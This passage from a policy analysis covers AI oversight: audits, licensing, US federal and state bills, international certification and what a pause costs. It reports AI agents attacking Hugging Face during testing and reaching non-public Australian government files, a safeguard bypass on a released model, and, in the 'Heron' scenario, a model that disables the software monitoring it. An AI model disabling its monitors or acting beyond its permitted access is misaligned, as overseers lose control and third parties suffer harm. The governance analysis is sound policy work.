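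Even so, the voluntary layers are faster. If developers meet the deadline, the United States will have some form of outside audit three months after the signing, long before any statute could require one. That makes the accord useful as a stopgap. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) uses the same reasoning to recommend that governments accept the companies' offer to help write standards, provided that government and civil society take part and somebody can enforce the standards.

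### One model's route through the Brookings proposal

Beier and MacCarthy set out in July how Congress could turn these layers into a legal procedure:

1. A neutral technical agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets standards with input from industry, academics and civil society.
2. The government approves independent auditing agencies.
3. One of these agencies audits each frontier model for three "material" risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control.
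4. The developer needs a licence from a designated government body, which relies on the audit. If a set time passes after the audit's submission, the audit counts as approved.
5. Developers face civil and criminal penalties for material non-compliance.
6. Federal law overrides state law on biological weapons and cybersecurity, and leaves other state law alone.

Suppose Congress has enacted all this and a company has just finished training a model called Heron. The company's lawyers first have to decide whether Heron is a frontier model. Beier and MacCarthy call thresholds based purely on computing power arbitrary, but they don't propose an alternative. If the law relied on capabilities instead, the company might have to test Heron fully to learn whether the law required testing.

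The company then uses Heron internally for four months, mainly to help build its successor. It needs no licence for this, because Beier and MacCarthy's proposal would cover only those who provide a model to the public. Internal use could therefore fall outside the whole procedure. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so the proposal would not have covered the incident that best illustrates its third risk, loss of control.

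When the company decides to sell Heron, it has to find an auditor. Suppose five developers each submit a model every two months, which makes 30 audits a year, and an audit takes one team three months. The country would need eight teams. If it had only four, they would finish 16 audits a year and the queue would grow by 14. The deadline in step 4 would not shorten this queue, because it starts to run only when somebody submits the finished audit. Heron is most likely to stall while waiting for an auditor, since qualified evaluators are already scarce.

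Missing standards could also delay Heron. Testers can ask a model to find software vulnerabilities and score the results, but there is no agreed test for whether a model would escape its developer's control. If NIST has not written that standard in time, the auditor has to wait or improvise. Heron might also be dangerous in ways the audit doesn't check. Beier and MacCarthy want standards strictly limited to their three risks, so the audit would not cover an ability to help make nerve gas. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

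Suppose the audit finds that Heron sometimes disables the software that monitors it. The auditor sends this finding to the licensing authority, which then has a fixed time to respond. Beier and MacCarthy model this deadline on the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, under which merging companies notify the US government and usually wait 30 days. If officials do nothing in that time, the companies can complete the merger. If the same rule applied to Heron, an overworked office could approve it despite the finding by missing the deadline. A drafter could prevent this by letting silence count as approval only when the auditor found no serious problem.

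Without deemed approval, a regulator could impose a pause that Congress never voted for by leaving applications unanswered, and the company would have no decision to appeal. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, has a similar rule. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model before its first release, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

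The cost depends on how often officials run out of time. If they leave a share d of audits unread, and miss a dangerous flaw with probability m in those they do read, their overall chance of missing it is

d + (1 − d) × m.

With d = 0.3 and m = 0.1, that comes to 0.37. If the company and the auditor each miss one flaw in ten, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.37 = 0.0037, almost four times what it would be if officials read everything. If the auditor only repeats the company's tests, the chance rises to 0.037. So a deadline does much less harm when the auditor is good than when the auditor is poor.

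Suppose Heron passes and goes on sale, and a month later an outsider finds a way around its safeguards, as happened with Fable 5 in June. The company told the auditor everything it knew, so it has broken no rule and the penalties don't apply. Beier and MacCarthy describe no power to suspend a licence in an emergency, and they want Congress to limit the export controls that the government used in June. Their criticism of those controls is sound, but a law based on it would need an emergency power that requires the government to give reasons and lets the company appeal.

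Finally, a state might act against Heron. Beier and MacCarthy would override state law on biological weapons and cybersecurity but not on loss of control, although it is one of their three material risks. A state could therefore write its own rules about models that escape control but not about models that help with hacking. The Hugging Face attack involved both, so the company and the state would probably spend the first months of any case arguing about which kind of incident it was.

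### Three bills in Congress

The three broad bills before Congress in early December 2026 answer some of these problems. All of them would set up a new regulator, but the comparison by Hashim and colleagues shows that they divide the work differently:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
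| Form | Revised House bill | Senate bill | House discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Department, if it finds the model dangerous | The new regulator, by refusing approval before release | The Commerce Secretary, who could also issue emergency orders |
| State law | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |

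Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues compare to the one the Trump administration already runs in practice. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote the original version with Trahan but has not formally joined the revised one.

The SAFE AI Act would have stopped Heron earliest, because government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models improve and require a minimum of human oversight, so CAISI could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. The other bills lack this power, which is the closest any of the bills comes to a standing authority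 to order a partial pause. Hashim and colleagues call the act the strongest of the three, but their main criticism is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, evaluators might not have full powers until July 2028. The emergency orders would be available almost at once.

The wording of a bill can decide how much it covers, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act shows. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which closes one of the loopholes in a simple count. But the official in charge could raise that number and not lower it. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a model that takes 8 × 10^26 operations today would take only 10^26 in two years, and the law would no longer cover it even though it would be just as dangerous.

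Under the same text, a developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and the spending tests. An independent start-up that had spent $20 billion on training but had sold nothing would not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor. The safety standard is also lenient. A developer has to reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it, so a very useful model could pass despite a substantial chance of disaster. By contrast, the 2023 open letter called for systems that were safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

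The bills also differ on how serious a risk must be before the government can step in. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, supported the bill but wanted officials to have tools for closing known gaps before a catastrophe was imminent.

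Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make it harder to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department could do so only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other agency could suspend a model. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from another order like June's, but it may be too slow to stop agents already attacking other people's computers.

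Any of these bills will need Republican support to become law while President Trump opposes strict rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and at least 56 to 44 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

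### State laws and the ten-year freeze

States have already enacted some of what Congress is still debating. *United States*, Jonathan Tam's guide to frontier AI rules for developers and their business partners, lists the main state laws. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

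Illinois was the first state to require annual third-party audits of developers of large-scale models. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the law, which may mean they think it is reasonable, or that it requires little more than they already planned to do. The audits begin in 2028 and check compliance, so how much they uncover will depend on how demanding the underlying duties are.

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year freeze on state AI laws into a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Shorter and narrower versions followed, and both sides have repeated their arguments over them.

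The main argument for a freeze is that complying with 50 sets of state rules costs more than complying with one. A developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state may set the rule for everyone, including voters elsewhere who had no say. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Supporters also point to foreign competition. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Representative Erin Houchin warned of falling behind China because of a "patchwork of fifty different state laws".

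The worry about inconsistent rules is fair, but those numbers do little to support it. States enacted only 131 of the 1,134 bills, about one in nine. Roughly $561 billion of the savings is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster adoption of AI, based on its own assumptions.

Opponents reply that a freeze removes state rules without putting anything in their place. Ten years is also a long time for a technology that changes this fast, and the 2025 proposal did not require Congress to build anything in the meantime. Brad Carson, who leads the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that state lawmakers had been a "backstop" while Congress stalled. He was objecting to the three-year clause in the Great American AI Act of June 2026. That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the same clause. They warned that the industry would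 use it in court to get state measures struck down, according to Broadband Breakfast. One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own AI safety bill died after the White House said it was "categorically opposed".

Some people who wanted a federal law did not think it was worth preempting state laws to get one. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged that as written it would do more harm than good because it preempted state laws. That seems right for any bill that removes state rules before its own are working.

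The administration has also tried to displace state laws without Congress. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, responds that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. No court has settled the matter, but pressure can lead states to weaken their laws without a ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026 while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it.

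By November the debate in Congress had moved towards a federal floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Her November revision would keep any state law that protects people better than the federal law does. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also promise "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

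Under a federal floor, someone still has to decide which law is stricter. A state might require companies to report incidents within two days but let them choose their own auditors, while federal law allows 15 days but requires a licensed auditor. Comparing the laws duty by duty would keep the two-day deadline and the licensed auditor, but comparing them as a whole could discard the state's faster reporting along with its weaker audit rule.

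California may soon test oversight at the state level. Rob Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from a state agency that would let California license evaluators, order a dangerous model shut down and cap the share of computing power that a company gives to AI systems doing AI research. Wiblin supports the plan, which is not yet law. If it passed in the ordinary way next year, it would take effect in January 2028. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has endorsed several parts of the plan but did not mention the cap.

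### Duplication, capture and gaps

Companies complain most about duplication. A developer could soon have to publish a framework in California, pay for an audit in Illinois and undergo a federal assessment, all covering the same tests. Regulators could avoid this by accepting one another's paperwork while making their own judgments. The cost is small for these companies anyway. A very large developer under the FRONTIER Act spends at least $10 billion over three years, or $3.3 billion a year on average, so even a $50 million audit would add about 1.5 percent to its annual spending.

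Capture is harder to prevent, because most schemes rely on auditors whom the developer selects and pays. The July FRONTIER Act forbids the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other but lets the developer pay for the work. Fathom argues that competition between licensed verifiers will improve their methods. Competition might also reward the verifier that is easiest to satisfy, since the developers are the customers.

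The bill addresses part of this problem well. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had assessed turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had reported the flaw and recommended a remedy that was ignored. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report flaws in writing. But officials may learn that an assessment was wrong only from an accident, when the kinds of harm the bill is about may already have happened.

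Government evaluators don't depend on the developer for their income, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. It also warns that a federal requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up with releases. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. Anthropic's contract with a single evaluator, Accenture, is worth an average of $200 million a year, twice what the Act would have authorised for overseeing all the companies.

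The firms can also influence the rules before anyone enforces them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the modest state proposals, which mirror what companies already do, have become law while the most demanding have not. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. A law that copies existing practice will not make the practice safer, but it is still worth having because a company can no longer abandon the practice when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

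The most serious objection to layered oversight is that it can leave gaps, because officials and auditors at each layer can assume that another layer has done the work. The auditor relies on the standards, the licensing authority relies on the audit, and Congress may leave a problem to the states while the states wait for Congress. The clearest example is a company's internal use of its own models. The AI Kill Switch Act was a response to the Hugging Face attack, but it covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents that happen outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill as written might not apply to a repeat.

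Drafters can look for such gaps by running a known incident through a bill, as with Heron, and asking at each step who would have had to act. They can also keep liability as a backstop. Amodei's November proposal would leave companies liable for the harm they cause even when they have followed the safety rules, so a developer whose model passed every check would still have a reason to look for what the checks missed. The Institute for Security and Technology considers this backstop the hardest part to write, because someone has to turn the principle into a standard that a court can apply. California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so a judge may have to start work on that standard before Congress does.

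## Layers of oversight between countries

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website for health insurance statistics and opened files that were not public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed the intrusion in September. An Australian government review found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. OpenAI was still testing the agent, so Australian regulators had no product to examine, and the company is subject mainly to American law.

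### What national rules leave out

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, explain why domestic regulation is not enough. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy exactly, and people almost anywhere can use it over the internet. Governments may also weaken their rules to help their companies, which pushes other governments to do the same. A national licence does not cover a model that a foreign company trains and uses abroad, and a national pause does not stop foreign developers.

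The size of the gap depends on which country pauses. The United States has roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). A European pause would therefore stop very little frontier training, while an American one would stop most of it, but only for a while. If the other countries doubled their computing power every six months, the rate Gan assumes, they would have as much within a year as the whole world has today.

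An international layer would apply the same minimum rule in several countries. It could also alert governments to incidents that start abroad, let them check on one another, and put countries that stay outside at a disadvantage.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would build that layer in the following steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for frontier models, starting with threats to public safety, where their interests overlap most.
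2. They create an International AI Organization, which checks whether each country's rules and regulators meet the standards. It certifies countries, not companies or models.
3. Each country regulates its own developers, for example through licences, audits and liability. A country with few experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.
4. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
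5. Members can also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries.
6. After a lead time, a country has to put these trade rules into its own law to keep its certificate.

Sanctions are often weakened because each government would like the others to bear the cost. The last step deals with this by making a government that stopped enforcing the trade rules lose its own certificate, so countries could avoid enforcement only by acting together.

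Certifying countries also protects trade secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends its own inspectors into nuclear facilities. A government with a leading AI laboratory might fear that foreign inspectors would take its methods back to their own countries. Under this proposal, American officials would inspect American laboratories.

Robert Trager, the lead author, updated the idea in a *Foreign Affairs* article of 3 December, which a Greek news site translated as *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026). His main example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 countries created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, not a treaty. FATF examines how well countries regulate their banks and puts those that fail on a grey list or a blacklist, which makes banks elsewhere wary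 of doing business there. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

Trager thinks governments could set up a similar body for AI within months. Its standards could require outside evaluation of developers and allow AI to build its own successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it. Laws are public, so the body could check, without sending anyone to California, whether the United States required companies to report incidents. Shlomit Wagman also prefers the financial model, arguing in Fortune that private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure, whereas nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities.

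Members could make a cap on training one of the minimum standards. Reviewing a country's laws is a weak check on a pause, though, because a government can pass the right law and then ignore violations. FATF plans to review each country about once every six years, while in Gan's model a secret programme catches up in a year or less. Collecting data from the companies that supply computing power, as Trager suggests, would help, but a pause would still need chip registers and inspections.

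Standards may also take longer than Trager's timetable suggests. Although the EU already had a law, a regulator and a common market, it postponed its AI Act's duties for standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 because the necessary standards and tools were not ready, according to *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (Haggard and McKinney, 2026).

The 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues excludes AI systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. There were good reasons for this, since private companies built nearly all the leading models and military agreements take longer. But a government that wanted to escape a pause could move its largest training run into the defence ministry. A moratorium based on the proposal would have to close that exception, and governments would resist this more than any other part of the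 scheme.

### A country that refuses to join

If a company left California for a small country that had no AI law and refused to join, members would stop selling it chips and cloud computing. Several governments could each block part of the supply, because chip-making depends not only on the Dutch and Taiwanese bottlenecks but also, as Trager points out, on German optical equipment, South Korean memory and Japanese materials. The company would probably fail to train a frontier model, but it could still run a stolen or openly published one.

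China would be much harder to pressure. It has a large home market, makes some of its own chips, and has lived with American chip restrictions for years, so members would have less left to threaten it with. It also has an alternative club, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it announced in July with 38 countries, according to *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন*, a column in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo.

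Import bans would also be hard to apply to Chinese models, because many are free to download and never pass through customs. Regulators could block subscriptions to an uncertified chatbot, but they could hardly tell whether the designers of an imported car had briefly used one. The bans would hurt members too. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said his company used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

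If the United States refused to join, the members would have little more than a quarter of the world's computing power. The countries that supply chips could in theory cut it off, but several of them depend on American military protection, and Washington could retaliate with export controls on the American technology their factories use. FATF's record suggests that a young organisation would be reluctant to penalise the United States. In 2016 FATF found that the country did not comply with its standard for identifying the real owners of companies, but put it on neither its grey list nor its black list.

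A simple inequality shows when trade rules are likely to work. Let R be a country's annual income from AI, s the share of it that comes from members' markets, C the yearly cost of meeting the standards, and V the yearly value the government puts on developing AI without limits. Joining pays when

s × R > C + V.

If R is $200 billion, s is 0.4 and C is $5 billion, the country gains by joining unless it values its freedom at more than $75 billion a year. A government that sees AI as an export industry would probably join, but one that expects the winner to dominate the world would not, whatever the size of the market. Trager is more hopeful and expects both the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do.

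The trading partners are therefore the natural place to start, and Trager and colleagues allowed for a small group of founders. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) proposes that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members open their combined markets only to companies whose models pass independent audits and pre-release safety tests. American companies could then face conditions abroad that their own government refuses to impose. But those conditions would apply to products on sale, so they would not stop a company from training a model or using it internally.

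### Overseeing agents that cross borders

Certification determines which countries may trade in AI, but it does not cover what an agent does while it is running. In the Brookings article *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, Signé and Yee Amezaga (2026) argue that oversight has to move from a model's output to what the whole system does, why someone allowed it to, and who is responsible. They want checks at several points while an agent is running, with monitoring, logs, a way to escalate problems to a person, and a remedy for people the agent harms. They also want those people to have a say in the rules.

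Huxiu's *从管模型到管行为* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the article, adds other measures and arranges them by how ready they are. Combined, the two texts give these levels:

| Level | What it would do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Record what an agent may do separately from what it can do, and give it as little access as possible | An unexpected route that stays within its permission |
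| Checks during use | Block or report a forbidden action within seconds | Behaviour that no rule anticipated |
| Affected people | Give them a voice in the rules and a way to challenge decisions | Most technical faults, and anything that needs a quick response |
| International standards | Make companies in different countries meet the same requirements | Countries that do not adopt them |

In the Australian case, the lower levels of oversight might have stopped the agent without any treaty, if its permissions had confined it to OpenAI's test servers and a check had blocked any connection beyond them. International standards would have mattered more afterwards, for example by requiring OpenAI to keep records that Australian officials could read and to notify them promptly.

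The commentary points out that people need minutes or hours to respond to an agent that acts in seconds. Two governments would need longer. An international body therefore cannot stop an agent in time, but it can require countries to make their companies install controls that can. Signé and Yee Amezaga's levels could form part of the standards that Trager's organisation would certify. The commentary also recommends specifying in each permission which country's law applies, because almost any online action by an agent may reach a server abroad.

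Other scholars writing for Brookings prefer a decentralised network of institutions to one central body, so that one failure does not bring down the whole system. A hostile government could not end the work by withdrawing. A network suits reporting and testing better than it suits a pause, because somebody has to decide when a pause starts and ends.

### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September 2026 France convened the UN Security Council to discuss AI, and Altman, Amodei, Delangue and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio addressed it. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported Altman as saying that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how dangerous they are, a fast system for reporting incidents, and secure channels through which governments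 and the operators of critical infrastructure could share information about threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

Amodei proposed systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and check one another's compliance, as well as a ban on AI help with biological weapons. Both men said their companies would slow down if safety required it. Their proposals would provide many of the mechanisms a pause needs, but they did not ask the Council to order one. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, according to Scripps News. "It is the product of choices."

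The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that rapid progress was "not a reason to pause its further development" and that international talks should not drift towards global governance, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Kratsios wanted governments to share good practice and build their own expertise.

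China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency planning and cross-border cooperation, and accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony". France wanted common rules under the UN, while Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026). China is therefore closer than the United States to accepting an international layer of oversight, though it did not propose a pause either.

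The UN Security Council can legally bind every UN member. In 2004 it required all states to outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups, and a resolution on AI and biological weapons could follow that model. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto, so the Council cannot impose a pause while the United States opposes one.

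### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on more in private talks than their speeches suggest. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments had already agreed in November 2024 that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons.

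When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But the next day Trump told reporters that the two had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms, as TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which leaves each side to decide what counts as major.

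The US and China still disagree about chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). In a Brookings commentary in July, *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander had recommended keeping export controls out of talks on AI risk. They suggested that experts exchange testing methods and ways of reducing risk, without binding commitments.

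The incident channel resembles what they proposed and is a sensible first step. A government that found signs of a secret training run during a pause would need someone to call before it concluded that the other side had cheated. But the channel sets no limit on training, and the two countries could use it for years without getting closer to one. Chips are also hard to separate from safety in a pause, because counting chips is the most practical way to check whether countries are complying.

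The G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and Trump expects Xi to attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the White House planned to press members not to create any new bodies to oversee AI. Britain then takes over the presidency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants an AI pact by the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027, possibly through a "coalition of the willing", according to the Greek site Enikos's summary of reporting by Politico. Few people know what the pact would contain, and Burnham is unlikely to make a major move in Miami.

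Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* lists seven measures that a UN advisory body proposed in 2024: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a network for training officials, a global fund, a data framework and a small UN office. The panel exists, and the next dialogue is due in May 2027. None of the seven could halt a model, but they would give countries without frontier laboratories a voice in standards that will affect them.

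### The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them for the time being. The other members promised not to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspections, in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. In 2026 the writer Sebastian Mallaby called for an AI equivalent.

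Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the model for the proposed AI treaty, did not work. It counts four more countries that have acquired the bomb since the treaty took effect, and argues that most American allies held back because they expected the United States to defend them. Israel built its weapons when American support was uncertain, and the same uncertainty is now leading South Koreans and Japanese leaders to reconsider going without their own.

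The critics are right that alliances mattered a great deal, but their count understates the treaty's effect. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so North Korea is the only member that has gone on to build a bomb, and it had to leave the treaty to do so openly. Alliances and the treaty also worked together. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to abandon a weapons programme, and the alliance gave South Korea a reason to stop. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975, which gave inspectors the right to check that it had.

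An alliance strategy for AI would require the United States to offer its allies something similar, such as reliable access to its best models and help against attacks. The June order against Anthropic instead cut off every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries. Allies that cannot count on American models have more reason to build their own.

Supporters of an AI treaty reply that a small number of suppliers could enforce it because chips, like fissile material, pass through few hands. For training, this is the strongest part of the comparison. But the IAEA counts eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and physics keeps that figure fairly constant, while the number of chips needed for a given ability keeps falling. A finished model, unlike plutonium, can also be copied. Control over chips can therefore delay the next generation of models but cannot recall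 the current one. Free Beacon notes that Chinese hackers have already used an openly available model against Taiwanese government websites. This is a good argument against trying to stop the spread of today's hacking tools, but it has little bearing on models that nobody has trained yet.

Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* notes that a government controls its nuclear weapons, but a superintelligence might pursue its own goals, so the country that built one might gain nothing from it. This difference could make agreement easier. Lee, in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, adds that Beijing has its own reason for caution, because AI that hacked state institutions or spread disinformation would threaten the stability of its political system. Governments that accepted a ban would then be giving up something they could not use safely anyway.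 This argument persuades only leaders who believe that control is the main problem, and Trump's speeches suggest that he does not.

The treaty is also the wrong precedent for a pause in one respect, because it was designed to stop other countries from catching up with five nuclear powers, while a pause on frontier training has to restrain the leaders themselves. Bernie Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate with Xi as Ronald Reagan did with Mikhail Gorbachev, and those talks are a closer match. They led to a 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, so no alliance held the agreement together. But each had enough other weapons to deter the other while it destroyed those missiles. Neither Washington nor Beijing has said what would make it feel as secure during a pause on AI.

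## What delay costs

Even a pause that every government kept would hold back whatever good the paused systems could have done. It is worth imposing only if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by enough to make up for that. Let V be the value at stake, meaning everything a catastrophe would destroy. Let c be the share of V that people lose by waiting, and Δp the fall in the chance of catastrophe that the wait brings. A pause is worth its cost if

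Δp × V > c × V, or simply Δp > c.

If pausing for a year loses 1 percent of the value, the pause has to cut the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point, for example from 10 percent to below 9. This slightly overstates the required cut, because waiting loses nothing if AI would have ended in disaster anyway. If p is the starting risk and c is the share of value lost, the risk reduction Δp must satisfy Δp > (1 − p) × c / (1 − c). The threshold is 0.91 points if the starting risk is 10 percent, and about half a point if it is 50 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo made the same point informally when he told Semafor that anyone who wants the growth and abundance has to avoid the risks.

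Most objections to a pause are about what belongs in c or how large Δp can be.

### Benefits that arrive later

The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI could prevent many of these deaths, people it would have saved would die during a delay. In a 2023 Brookings commentary, John Villasenor argued that a moratorium would postpone benefits in drug development, diagnosis, weather forecasting, education and legal services, and that large AI systems would also bring benefits nobody could foresee. R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023) made a similar case, citing early detection of strokes and cancers, new treatments for Alzheimer's disease, and cheaper energy.

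The death toll gives a rough value for c. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76 percent of the world's population. If AI ended all deaths on the day it arrived, roughly that share of the people now alive would die during a one-year delay, so the 1 percent in the example is not absurd. AI could not work that quickly, but it might make life better as well as longer.

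During a pause on frontier training, students and people who need legal help could keep using existing models. Bostrom, who is wary of long delays, doubts that systems just short of general intelligence would quickly reduce death rates, because most treatments need long trials and then years to reach everyone. The R Street authors also expected many of the breakthroughs to take years. But even with slow trials, a drug that enters them a year later reaches patients a year later, unless it would have spent that year waiting for a trial to begin.

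Customers would also lose other services. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that stops improving its models, puts all its computing power into safety research, and then resumes development at the pace it would have followed anyway. In the main scenario, the least costly such pause lasts 7.5 months, and customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of AI services over five years, but about half of the value over the first two years. If safety research turns out to be less productive, the pause lasts a year and customers lose 13 percent over five years. These figures overstate the loss from a halt to training alone, because Gan's laboratory also stops serving customers while it does the safety research.

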